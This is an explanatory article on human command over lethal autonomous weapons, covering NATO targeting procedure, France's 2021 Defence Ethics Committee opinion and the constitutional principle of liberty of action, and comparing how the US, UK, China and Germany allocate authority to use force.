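# Human command over lethal force in military AI: chain of command, liberty of action and continuity of control

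## How orders reach weapons, and what autonomy changes

Military command carries a government's decision to use force to the people who apply it. Orders pass down the chain of command from political leaders, through generals and their staffs, to a pilot or a gun crew, and reports come back up. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now sorts surveillance images and proposes targets, and in some weapons it also picks the target and starts the attack. Governments that buy such systems generally promise that humans will stay in command. France's promise is one of the most explicit, and its main text is the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021).

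What the promise covers is hard to judge without knowing who decides what in a strike that involves no such software.

### An ordinary strike

Suppose a NATO force is at war and an enemy truck-mounted rocket launcher fires on allied troops, drives off and hides. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out how the alliance would destroy it.

Orders begin with political decisions by the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments. The Council sets the operation's objectives and approves the rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom the force may fire. It also approves "target sets", broad classes of target such as the enemy's rocket artillery, and limits how much collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) commanders may accept on their own authority. NATO's supreme commander in Europe turns these decisions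 into military guidance. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, turns the guidance into an operation plan with an annex on targeting. In the French forces, as the Defence Ethics Committee notes, each operation order also sets out the chain of responsibility for opening fire.

Intelligence officers meanwhile build a file on what the launcher is, where it operates and how its loss would affect the enemy. A board under the task force commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks the file against the objectives, the rules of engagement and the law. The legal adviser gives an opinion, but the commander is responsible for the decision. If the launcher passes and ranks high enough, the commander puts it on the joint prioritised target list, which NATO treats as a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to attack the targets on it. Staff then plan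 the attack and wait, because the launcher moves and they can't set a time in advance.

Then a surveillance drone finds the launcher. Specialists work out its coordinates while the drone's crew keeps watching to confirm that it is the same launcher and to learn which civilians live and move around it. An officer who holds "target engagement authority", the delegated power to approve a strike, checks the remaining restrictions and gives the final approval. If the expected civilian harm exceeds what that officer may accept, the decision goes to someone who may accept it. If the aircraft belongs to a country with stricter rules, that country's representative at headquarters can refer the target home. The pilot fires. Afterwards, cockpit video and mission reports go back up the chain, and staff assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to attack again.

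NATO exempts close combat and self-defence from this procedure, so an infantry section under fire does not wait for a board. Even in planned strikes, NATO wants control delegated as low as reasonably possible, which armed forces call subsidiarity. Under the chain of command, then, whoever approves a shot need not be a general, but they hold that power from someone above, within limits, and must report on how they used it. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report to the French National Assembly, describes the same division of labour, in which political authorities authorise the use of force, the military chain carries it out, and an operator judges the concrete situation at the moment of action. He considers this link between politics, command and judgement central to democratic control over force.

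### The law at each step

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on nearly all of these decisions.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only what is military. NATO tells its forces that, if in doubt about a normally civilian object, they should presume it is civilian. The United States entered a formal reservation on this point because it holds that customary law contains no such presumption.

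Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Nobody has a formula for weighing the destruction of a rocket launcher against harm to a family in the next house. NATO uses a technical method to estimate the harm, but insists that the estimate aids the commander's judgement and does not replace it.

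The duty to take precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods of attack that spare civilians as far as practicable. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so the duty lasts as long as anyone can still stop the attack.

### Critical functions and the "loop"

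Many of a weapon's functions can be automated without affecting human command over lethal force. The Defence Ethics Committee, for example, sees no particular ethical problem in software that holds an aircraft at a set altitude. The dispute is about the critical functions of identifying, classifying, selecting and engaging targets. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any "weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", and PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has quoted this definition. In this broad sense, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it.

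Such weapons are not new. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects US warships, detects, classifies and engages incoming threats by itself once the crew has activated it. Pribetich points out that even mines and traps are autonomous in a minimal sense. French officials reserve the term "fully autonomous" for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation and act outside the limits that command has set. Many disputes in this field arise because people use "autonomous" for both kinds of weapon.

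Remote operation leaves the decision to fire with the crew. The crew of a Reaper drone sits at a ground station and does everything over a communications link that a crew on board would do.

Specialists usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop" of observation, decision and action. A human "in the loop" takes part directly in the decision: a drone finds a rocket launcher and holds fire until an operator approves. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that can act by itself, so the drone attacks unless the operator stops it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes between launch and impact. These labels are useful but coarse. As de Rochegonde explains in *Deus ex machina* (2022), French doctrine grades weapons function by function, from navigation and observation through aiming to the decision to fire, and a single drone may fly itself to the area but still need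 a human to release the weapon. "In the loop" is therefore uninformative unless we know which function it refers to. The time available to intervene also limits how much control a human "on the loop" has.

A decision-support system may search drone footage, mark likely launchers and rank them, but it does not carry out attacks, and a human formally decides what happens next. On paper this clearly distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, but the distinction is harder to maintain in a busy headquarters. Pribetich warns that human intervention can shrink to formally validating decisions that automated systems have already largely prepared or steered. The Defence Ethics Committee excluded decision-support systems from its 2021 opinion because they are not lethal in themselves, though it granted that they raise ethical questions. An army could therefore follow the 2021 opinion fully and still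 let software draw up most of its target list. The committee addressed military AI more broadly in its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (2025).

### The same strike with software in it

In the rocket launcher example, the search might change first, with software scanning the drone footage and flagging possible launchers. Every approval in the chain would remain, and an officer would still authorise the strike. But analysts would only check what the software flagged, and a human might never see a vehicle it missed. The change appeals to armed forces because, as Pribetich observes, small staffs can now do work that used to require much larger teams of analysts, and do it faster.

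In the next case, a loitering munition replaces the aircraft. This small drone carries a warhead and circles until it has a target. It recognises the launcher and will dive in thirty seconds unless the operator objects, so final approval has become a veto. This matters because inaction by a distracted or unsure officer used to prevent an attack and now allows it.

In the final case, there is no operator. A commander sends the munition over a valley for two hours with instructions to attack any launcher of a given type. Governments still choose the objectives, the rules of engagement and the target sets, and the commander still decides where, when and against what to use the munition. But identification has moved earlier, to the engineers who taught the software what a launcher looks like and the officials who tested it. If the software learned this from data, people may not be able to interpret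 the patterns it relies on, which is one of the risks the Defence Ethics Committee lists.

The proportionality judgement also comes earlier and is cruder. The officer in the ordinary strike weighed one launcher on one road against the people known to be near it, whereas the commander of the munition has to consider everything that might plausibly be near any launcher in the valley during those two hours.

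No human now approves the attack on this particular vehicle at this particular minute. If a school bus pulls up beside it, the attack stops only if somebody foresaw the case and wrote a rule for it, and the sensor recognises the bus. A communications link would let a human cancel the attack, but only if the link works and somebody is watching.

Autonomy also changes the report back. In an ordinary strike the chain of command knows the target before the attack, but with an autonomous munition it may learn only afterwards what was struck. If the munition hit a civilian lorry, the inquiry would have several decisions to examine. The committee lists the questions investigators would face in a comparable case, in which an automatic ship-defence gun destroys a non-hostile aircraft. They would ask who decided to use the system in that environment, whether those people knew of the potential error,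 and whether the designers had documented the risk. These questions have answers, but they concern choices that different people made, perhaps years apart.

Humans are therefore still involved in such a strike. They now make most of their decisions through what the French call the employment framework: the targets, area, time limits, constraints and rules of engagement that command sets for one mission. How much human command remains depends heavily on how tight that framework is and whether the weapon can leave it.

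### The French opinion of 2021

The minister of the armed forces requested the opinion on 10 January 2020, which the Defence Ethics Committee gives as the date of its establishment, and the committee delivered it on 29 April 2021. The minister nominates all eighteen members, who included a former chief of the defence staff, serving officers and ministry officials, as well as a historian, a neurologist and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre. The government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons, saying that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", so the committee was endorsing settled policy when it rejected them. It advised France not to use, make or export them, arguing that they would break the chain of command, violate the constitutional principle that leaves the government free to dispose of the armed forces, give no assurance of compliance with humanitarian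 law and offend military ethics. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, to which command assigns critical functions within limits, and attached 25 guidelines on their design and use. It also wanted research to continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against fully autonomous weapons.

The committee's opinions advise political and military authorities but do not bind them. Their standing is still slightly unclear. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE1*, a parliamentary amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise, remark that the 2025 opinion is not the government's official position, although the committee prepared it in consultation with the government. France has used the 2021 text officially, stating in a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons that its proposals built on the recommendations of its "independent"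 committee (France, 2021).

### Why the French speak of command

Most of the international debate is framed in terms of human control, especially "meaningful human control". This framing focuses on whether a person understands what a weapon will do and has the time and means to stop it. The committee also often uses the word "control", but it wants autonomy in weapons examined solely in terms of what is specific to armed forces, namely their constitutional mission, the legal status of soldiers and the law governing combat. From that standpoint, the most important concepts are command (the authority to take a decision), situation assessment, delegation of authority and the assignment of tasks.

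The last two are easy to confuse, but the French position depends on distinguishing them. A commander can delegate authority to a lower commander, who can then be blamed, relieved or court-martialled, but can give a weapon only tasks. The committee reasons that a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility. Its autonomy is a product of automation, which relies on software whose rules people wrote. This is also why the committee distrusts the word "autonomous", which in philosophy means giving rules to oneself.

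Judging an attack by human control can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by command. A drone operator with a clear picture, plenty of time and a working abort button might attack a village on a private impulse. He has complete control over the weapon, but nobody with authority ordered the attack. A frigate captain acting under valid orders might switch a close-in gun to automatic as missiles approach. No human judges each missile, but an unbroken chain of authority connects the government to the gun. Someone who cares mainly about human control will have questions about the captain's gun, while someone who cares mainly about command will worry far more about the drone operator. Judging by command can also miss cases where every signature is in place but the people in the chain approve whatever the screen shows them. The committee tries to address this by making situation assessment,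 the commander's own reasoning from the facts to a decision, a duty that command may not give up.

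## Liberty of action: the French constitutional principle applied to weapons

The Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous weapons, calling their use "absolutely contrary" to the constitutional principle of "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces" (*nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée*, literally "necessary free disposal of armed force"). Under this principle, the government must be able to use the country's forces as it decides. The committee's claim is bolder than an ethical objection, since a minister can change an ethics policy but not the Constitution. It is also harder to defend, because the principle's name does not appear in the Constitution and judges have developed it in disputes about soldiers' rights.

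### The articles behind the principle

The French Constitution of 1958 divides authority over the armed forces among several offices. Article 5 makes the President of the Republic the guarantor of national independence, territorial integrity and respect for treaties, and says the President must ensure the continuity of the state. Article 15 makes the President commander-in-chief. But Article 20 puts the armed forces at the disposal of the Government, meaning the prime minister and the other ministers, and Article 21 makes the prime minister responsible for national defence. Read separately, these articles leave it unclear who decides to use force.

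The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French legislation against the Constitution, read the four articles together in its *Decision no. 2014-432 QPC of 28 November 2014*. It held that the Government, under the authority of the President, decides on the use of the armed forces. Liberty of action follows from this power, because a government that decides on the use of force needs forces it can use.

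In practice the President takes precedence, and the court's formula confirms this, according to Chemins de mémoire's *La subordination du militaire au politique* (2023). But the President may have to share the decision. In 2001 President Chirac and Prime Minister Jospin, who came from rival parties, jointly decided that France would join the American operation in Afghanistan, and Chirac announced it on television.

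The court stated the government's power "without prejudice" to Article 35, which defines Parliament's role. Parliament authorises declarations of war. For any other intervention abroad, the government decides alone, but it must inform Parliament within three days of the start and explain its objectives. Parliament may then debate the intervention, but without a vote. If the intervention lasts longer than four months, the government needs Parliament's authorisation to continue.

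### Soldiers in court

The 2014 decision arose from a village council election that March in Garat, in western France, won by a career navy serviceman, Dominique de L. French law barred serving soldiers from local councils and gave a winner ten days to choose between the seat and the job. He did not choose, so the law presumed that he preferred the job, and an administrative court annulled his election at the request of the prefect, the state's local representative. During the case he raised a "priority question of constitutionality" (QPC), which lets litigants challenge a statute already in force. He argued that the ban infringed citizens' equal right to hold public office under the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789.

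The Conseil constitutionnel began by stating that soldiers' service in elected office "cannot violate this requirement of freedom to dispose of the armed forces", but it did not decide the case on that principle. It applied the test it uses when a law bars any profession from elected office: whether the ban goes manifestly beyond what is necessary to protect voters' freedom of choice or elected officials' independence. The court upheld the ban for departmental councils and for the councils that groups of municipalities share, but struck it down for municipal councils because it took no account of a soldier's rank, duties or posting, or of the size of the municipality. In its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2014-432 QPC du 28 novembre 2014* (2014), the court says it had never examined a ban this broad. It left the municipal ban in force until 2020 at the latest to give Parliament time to replace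 it.

Three months later the court ruled on *arrêts*, a disciplinary sanction that restricts where soldiers may go outside duty hours. Two servicemen, Pierre T. and Michaël G., argued that Parliament had failed in its duty by leaving the details to a government decree. In *Décision n° 2014-450 QPC du 27 février 2015* (2015), the Conseil constitutionnel cited the same four articles and reasoned that liberty of action implies forbidding or restricting soldiers' exercise of some rights that other citizens enjoy. It upheld the sanction because the confinement was not a deprivation of liberty, the code of military justice capped it at sixty days, and soldiers had the right to see their files and defend themselves.

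A non-commissioned officer in the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, asked the state to apply the European Union directive's limit of 48 working hours a week to his branch. The ministers of the armed forces and the interior replied that liberty of action prevented this. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, explained its ruling in *European directive on working time* (2021). It affirmed the "constitutional requirement of free disposal of armed force" but rejected the officer's request because, as its case-law digest records, gendarmes in his branch already worked less than 48 hours a week. It therefore did not have to choose between the Constitution and the directive.

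Prime Minister Jean Castex (2021) welcomed the ruling and took the principle to imply that the forces must be available at all times and in all places. *Le Conseil d'État juge applicable aux militaires la directive européenne*, in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, criticised the judges for still accepting that the directive covers soldiers, with exceptions. The government had wanted soldiers fully excluded. In an answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, it argued that even partial application was incompatible with the way a fully professional army works, and it cited the 2014 and 2015 decisions.

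Liberty of action has not protected military discipline from every challenge. In January 2024 a superior disciplined Christophe J., a gendarmerie lieutenant, who then objected that the law did not require anyone to tell him he could remain silent. The court agreed in April 2025 and struck down part of the provision on soldiers' right to defend themselves. Ten years earlier, it had cited that provision as a safeguard when it upheld disciplinary arrest. Its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2025-1137 QPC du 30 avril 2025* (2025) does not mention liberty of action.

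### Two meanings of "liberty of action"

Official French bodies have translated the principle into English in at least three ways. The Conseil constitutionnel uses "freedom to dispose of the armed forces" and the Conseil d'État uses "free disposal of armed force". Only the Defence Ethics Committee's version contains the word "action", which has no equivalent in the French.

The addition matters because "liberty of action" is also the obvious translation of *liberté d'action*, a classic French principle of war that Marshal Foch taught to staff officers before the First World War. Under this principle, a commander should keep the ability to choose when, where and how to fight, whatever the enemy does. "Freedom of manoeuvre" is a less confusing name for it. The committee's opinion also uses "freedom of action" in a strategic sense, in a passage on national resilience taken from France's 2017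 defence review.

The constitutional principle concerns the government's liberty of action, whereas freedom of manoeuvre belongs to a commander and is obstructed mainly by the enemy. The obstacles to the government's liberty that French judges have considered came from the state's own forces, when a soldier held a council seat or claimed a right to rest.

Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions to destroy air-defence radars inside a marked area. The enemy jams the radio link and moves the radars ten kilometres beyond the boundary. If the munitions can redraw the boundary themselves, they may still find the radars, and the commander gains freedom of manoeuvre. But the government loses liberty of action in the constitutional sense, because nobody with authority decided to attack anything in the new area. That area might contain a refugee camp or lie in a neutral country.

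The committee lists several benefits of partially autonomous weapons, including reacting faster than the enemy, fighting off swarms of drones and penetrating dense air defences, all of which help a commander manoeuvre. It even concedes that in exceptional cases a weapon that overrides its specifications could bring an operational advantage, and that command might find this acceptable. But it would require the chain of command to approve any new limits explicitly, even in an emergency. An officer who took "liberty of action" in the military sense could use the phrase to argue for the same weapons that the committee used it to reject.

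### The committee's argument, step by step

The committee asserts the conflict with the Constitution in a sentence and does not set out the steps. It does supply the parts. It derives the principle from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21, and lists it among the features that make military action legally unique. It also describes as "a key point" that military leaders are accountable for engagements under the authority of the President and the government. A fair reconstruction of the argument would be:

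1. The government, under the President's authority, decides on the use of armed force.
2. Nothing may obstruct the government in exercising that power.
3. A weapon that can rewrite its own mission obstructs the government.
4. The French armed forces therefore may not use such a weapon.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. None of them is absurd, but each needs more support than the committee gives it.

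### Does the government decide on every use of force?

The Constitution clearly supports the claim that the government decides whether France fights, but it is less clear that this power extends to choosing a munition's target. The court's phrase, *emploi de la force armée*, can refer to sending an army abroad or to a particular attack. The official English translation, "deployment of the armed forces", suggests only the first meaning. On that narrow reading, a weapon that picks a new target in a war the government chose takes no power from the government. Ministers do not approve individual shots in an ordinary strike either.

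As the committee's remark about accountability suggests, the officers who approve a strike act under the government's authority, so they carry its decision through to the target. If that decision stopped having effect once the troops had left port, the government would have little armed force left at its disposal.

Article 35 strengthens the reply, although the committee does not use it. It requires the government to tell Parliament what an intervention is for, and after four months Parliament votes on whether to continue. Ministers cannot reliably tell Parliament their objectives if their weapons may switch to different ones.

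This reasoning is convincing when a weapon crosses a border or starts attacking a new class of target, but much weaker when it destroys the right kind of launcher 300 metres outside its assigned area. The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon covers both cases, since in each the weapon has exceeded the limits set by command, but only the larger departures look like a constitutional problem.

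### May nothing obstruct the government?

This premise overstates French law. In the navy serviceman's case, the court declared that elected office must not interfere with liberty of action, but it still struck down the ban on municipal office. The judges who upheld disciplinary arrest pointed to its limits and safeguards. Soldiers have since gained the right to be told that they may remain silent. Under these decisions, liberty of action is a serious public interest that can justify restrictions on soldiers, but other constitutional requirements still apply.

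The committee could rely instead on a more modest premise. In these disputes, liberty of action conflicted with a person's right to hold office, rest or remain silent. A weapon has no such right for a judge to weigh. Perhaps the principle is close to absolute when only a machine's independence is at stake.

But the armed forces also have a constitutional mission to protect national independence and territory, which the committee lists next to liberty of action without ranking the two. A government facing defeat could argue that it needed fully autonomous weapons to carry out this mission. The committee expects France to manage with partially autonomous weapons and research into countermeasures. This military forecast may well be right, but if it proved wrong, the two constitutional requirements would conflict, and the committee does not explain which should take priority.

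### Would a weapon that rewrites its mission obstruct the government?

One objection is that a perfectly obedient machine might give the government more liberty of action than a human soldier could. French ministers and judges have invoked the principle to keep soldiers available, disciplined and politically neutral. A drone cannot hold a council seat and has no right to rest. It can also meet Castex's standard of availability at all times and in all places more easily than a gendarme can. The committee itself counts "permanence", the ability to stay in an area for a long time, among the advantages of partially autonomous weapons.

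The committee can accept all of this. The weapon it rejects can by definition leave the limits that command has set, so it is not perfectly obedient. On this reading, the constitutional argument is against unreliable weapons, and the committee can consistently accept reliable ones with a good deal of automation. But liberty of action then gives no reason to keep humans in the chain of command. French law forbids soldiers to carry out unlawful orders, so the government never had an unlimited right to their obedience, and an army of machines that always obeyed would also be dangerous.

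Soldiers also depart from their instructions. A lieutenant who loses radio contact and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge will change the plan, and his superiors want him to. Why would the same behaviour by a munition obstruct the government?

The ruling on disciplinary arrest suggests an answer. Discipline is one way a government keeps control of people who use their own judgement, such as lieutenants, but it does not work on a munition. The army can punish the officer who launched the munition, but if that officer could not have foreseen the new mission, it would be punishing someone who did not choose that mission.

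A harder objection is that the government might consent to such a weapon. The committee insists that people write all of a weapon's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules", and it notes that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms. Suppose ministers knowingly buy a weapon that can revise its mission, and order its use. They have used the armed forces exactly as they wished, so it is hard to see how the weapon obstructs their liberty of action.

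Liberty of action does not require that a government be able to change its mind after a weapon has left. If it did, artillery shells would be unconstitutional, since nobody can recall them, and no one thinks they are. The person who orders a shell fired has chosen what to fire at, whereas someone who launches a weapon that may choose any mission has not made that choice, even if they signed the order.

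The two servicemen's complaint about disciplinary arrest is a closer legal parallel than anything the committee cites. They argued that Parliament had failed to exercise its power by leaving the rules to a decree. French constitutional law recognises this kind of complaint, but the court dismissed theirs because legislation already limited the sanction's length and gave the soldiers safeguards. By analogy, a government that let software choose missions would be failing to exercise its power over armed force, unless it had first set adequate limits. This seems a better argument than one based on obstruction. It would require extending the law, however, because the servicemen's complaint concerned Parliament's powers and a decree, not ministers and a machine. It would also allow a weapon to rewrite some of its rules within firm outer limits.

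### Who benefits from the principle, and who could invoke it

Liberty of action protects the executive and does little for people under fire. A weapon that destroys an inhabited apartment block exactly as ordered is fully compatible with the principle. The committee also objects on grounds of humanitarian law and military ethics, which address the victims more directly, so the constitutional argument cannot replace those objections.

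The principle matters a great deal to French voters, but it does not protect people who live near a target. Under Article 20 the government answers to Parliament, and voters can hold it responsible for a war only if it controls the forces that fight. France also has historical reasons to fear an army with its own political will. The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary notes that a law of 1872 took the vote away from serving soldiers. It quotes an official commission that attributed the law to distrust of an army that had been the instrument of the 1851 coup d'état. Soldiers could vote again only from 1945. A weapon that set its own missions would have no politics, but it would be another armed force that elected leaders did not direct.

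No court appears to have applied liberty of action to a weapon. The Defence Ethics Committee cites only the decisions on local office and disciplinary arrest. The closest case on its facts began in October 2014, when a gendarme threw an offensive grenade during clashes with opponents of a dam and killed a protester, Rémi F. His father objected to the case going to courts specialising in military matters, since police officers who do the same work answer to ordinary courts. The judges rejected his challenge. Their *Commentaire, Décision n° 2018-756 QPC du 17 janvier 2019* (2019) bases the rejection on the special duties, offences and penalties that come with military status, not on liberty of action.

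It is also hard to see who would bring a case about an autonomous weapon. A litigant can use a QPC only against a statute, and only to defend a right or freedom that the Constitution guarantees. Liberty of action is a power of the government, so a victim could not claim it as a right. Members of Parliament can refer a bill to the Conseil constitutionnel before it becomes law, but a government seldom needs a statute specifying how a new weapon selects its missions. Ministers could invoke the principle, but they would have little reason to use it against a weapon they wanted.

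## Who commands the armed forces under other constitutions

Every state has some rule about who may order its forces to fight, so states other than France could make an argument like the French one. The argument's strength depends on who holds that power and whether the holder may give it away. Titles are a poor guide to who holds it. Chemins de mémoire explains that the kings of Spain and Belgium command their forces only in form, and that the presidents of Italy and Portugal have similar titles while their governments make the decisions.

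### The United States

Article II of the American Constitution makes the President "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy", and Congress has enacted a chain of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* covers both. Under section 162(b) of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2011), orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the head of a combatant command, such as Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Two civilians therefore rank above every general in the field. But the section begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so it would be hard to use against a president who took people out of the chain.

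Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but that power is weaker in practice than on paper. Government lawyers hold that the President needs congressional approval only for operations whose expected "nature, scope, and duration" amount to war in the constitutional sense. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* examines this test and the President's claim to exclusive authority over national self-defence. Such reasoning gives heavy weight to the danger to American troops. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign over Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute that limits unauthorised operations, partly because American forces ran little risk. Unmanned weapons reduce that risk further. Presidents also act without Congress in larger wars. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would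 ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly voted against the annual defence bill partly because President Trump defied Congress in going to war with Iran.

Autonomous systems could further erode Congress's role. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has studied software that defends a computer network by attacking the attacker's network. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Deeks (2020) points out that legislators may not know such a system exists. Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on who approves offensive cyber operations. Once the system is running, attacks and counterattacks happen too fast for anyone to consult Congress. Afterwards, overseers would have to reconstruct what opaque software did in a conflict with no battlefield for journalists to visit.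 The armed forces must report certain cyber operations to Congress within 48 hours, but two automated systems could escalate a long way in that time.

Armed robots could have the same effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) discusses a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each accompanied by a robot with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot registers the shots and reacts at once, although neither government has decided to fight.

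Whether such a system would breach American law depends partly on whether the President has delegated power to it. The French committee would say he has not, since it holds that a weapon can receive only tasks. Deeks is less sure, and in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she suggests that letting a machine start hostilities in self-defence may amount to a delegation, as when President Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons. Her longer study, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, lists problems with such grants even when the recipient is human. They can blur political accountability, the recipient may depart from the President's intent, and grants to anyone below the Secretary of Defense move control of war from civilians to soldiers. The general statute on presidential delegation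 covers only agency heads and Senate-confirmed officials, which plainly excludes a machine. But the statute doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves intact whatever inherent power to delegate the President has.

If the President orders that a detected missile launch will automatically trigger a counter-attack, this can be described as the President's own decision, made in advance and on a condition, which the machine merely carries out. On that description the President keeps command, for the same reason that French ministers who knowingly bought such a weapon would keep their liberty of action. Congress, however, has no opportunity to act between the warning and the war. It loses little power if the machine only fends off an attack, which presidents may do without its approval, but much more if the machine strikes another country's territory.

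Deeks also thinks autonomy could strengthen civilian control, because programmers have to fix a system's objectives and legal limits before anyone uses it. Lawyers and officials from the State Department and the National Security Council could therefore demand a part in choices that officers now make alone on the battlefield, though she expects the armed forces to resist.

Congress also has some control through legislation. A 2018 law authorises military responses in cyberspace to sustained campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks observes that this law may also limit the use of force, because a system that relies on it must first identify the attacker. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's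 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also turn the Pentagon's own requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", set out in Directive 3000.09, into law. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

American allies have not settled the question of delegation either. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a report funded by Australia's defence department, includes a brief by Deeks. The brief recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems.

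### The United Kingdom

British ministers can order the use of force without a statute or a parliamentary vote. They act under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that the government now exercises in the monarch's name. In 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the House of Commons should be able to debate a deployment beforehand, except in an emergency. In 2013 it asked the Commons to approve military action in Syria and lost the vote. It did not consult Parliament before bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 or Houthi targets in Yemen in January 2024. Deeks infers from the 2018 strikes that the government will follow the convention only for premeditated, offensive deployments of military forces, which would exclude most highly autonomous cyber operations.

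British courts do not enforce constitutional conventions and have generally declined to review decisions to use force. A minister who fielded a fully autonomous weapon would breach no constitutional text comparable to Article 20 of the French Constitution, but would still have to answer to Parliament for what the weapon did. If the weapon had chosen its own mission, however, the minister could explain only why the government had bought and launched it.

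Since the Bill of Rights of 1689, the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime, and Parliament still passes a new act every five years to keep the law on military discipline in force. If it refused, commanders would lose the legal power to punish disobedient soldiers. Losing that power would have much less effect on a force made up mostly of drones, although Parliament could still refuse to pay for them.

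Britain's most extreme delegation of force is to the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines. Each prime minister writes them sealed letters with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. By most accounts, one option is to let the commander decide whether to retaliate. A prime minister could instruct a machine to retaliate, but it makes sense to leave the decision only to someone whose judgement the prime minister has reason to trust.

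### China

China's National Defence Law places the armed forces under the leadership of the Communist Party. Mao Zedong stated the principle in 1938: the Party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the Party. The formal arrangements in the constitution resemble those of other states. Article 93 puts the armed forces under a Central Military Commission, whose chairman has overall responsibility, and Article 94 makes the chairman answerable to the legislature, the National People's Congress. But the Party has its own commission with the same name, the same chairman, Xi Jinping, and normally the same members. Inside military units, commanders share authority with Party committees and political commissars, who are officers responsible for political loyalty.

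A Chinese official could easily adapt the French committee's argument. A weapon that changed its own mission would escape the Party's command, just as a general would if he used his troops for his own ends. The conclusion would be the same, but it would protect a ruling party that voters cannot remove, whereas the French argument indirectly serves voters. The official could reject fully autonomous weapons on this ground and welcome obedient ones as more dependable than soldiers.

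### Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives command of the armed forces to the minister of defence in peacetime (Article 65a). Command passes to the chancellor once the country formally enters a "state of defence" (Article 115b).

In 1994 Germany's constitutional court ruled on the country's part in military operations over the former Yugoslavia and in Somalia. It held that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send troops to fight abroad, normally in advance. Deeks notes that the government may act first in cases of imminent danger, but must then promptly seek approval. A weapon that opened hostilities by itself would deprive the Bundestag of its prior vote. The 2005 statute that implements the rule defines a deployment by the involvement of German soldiers in armed operations, so a government might argue that unmanned weapons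 fall outside it. That argument looks weak as long as soldiers launch the weapons.

The Federal Constitutional Court's best-known decision on the use of force at home is its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without resistance. In response to this case and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill. Six people challenged the Act, arguing that as frequent flyers they might be on board such an aircraft.

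One of the court's objections concerned who gave the order. For a disaster that affects more than one of Germany's federal states, the Basic Law assigns the decision to use the armed forces to the "Federal Government", meaning the chancellor and all the ministers. The Act let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, whenever the cabinet could not act in time, as would nearly always happen with a hijacked aircraft. The court held that urgency did not justify this, and that if the cabinet could not decide quickly enough, the state could not take the measure at all. In 2012 the full court relaxed a separate part of the judgment and allowed military weapons in catastrophes, but it confirmed that the whole cabinet must decide even in urgent cases.

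This ruling partly answers the hardest objection to the French argument, that a government might consent to a weapon that revises its own mission. The German parliament had consented to the minister's power by statute, and the court still struck it down. If the cabinet may not leave such a decision to its own defence minister, it can hardly leave it to software. But the ruling covers disasters inside Germany and relies on a clause that names the whole government, partly to protect the interests of the federal states, so it has little bearing on an artillery officer abroad, whose orders come from a single minister under Article 65a.

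### Protecting the person attacked

The court's other objection would have applied no matter who gave the order. The passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft can neither escape nor influence what happens. A state that shot down the aircraft to save people on the ground would use the deaths of those on board as a means, and so would treat them as "mere objects". The court held that this violates human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law protects absolutely. It rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. It also accepted evidence from the pilots' association that people on the ground can seldom know what is happening on board.

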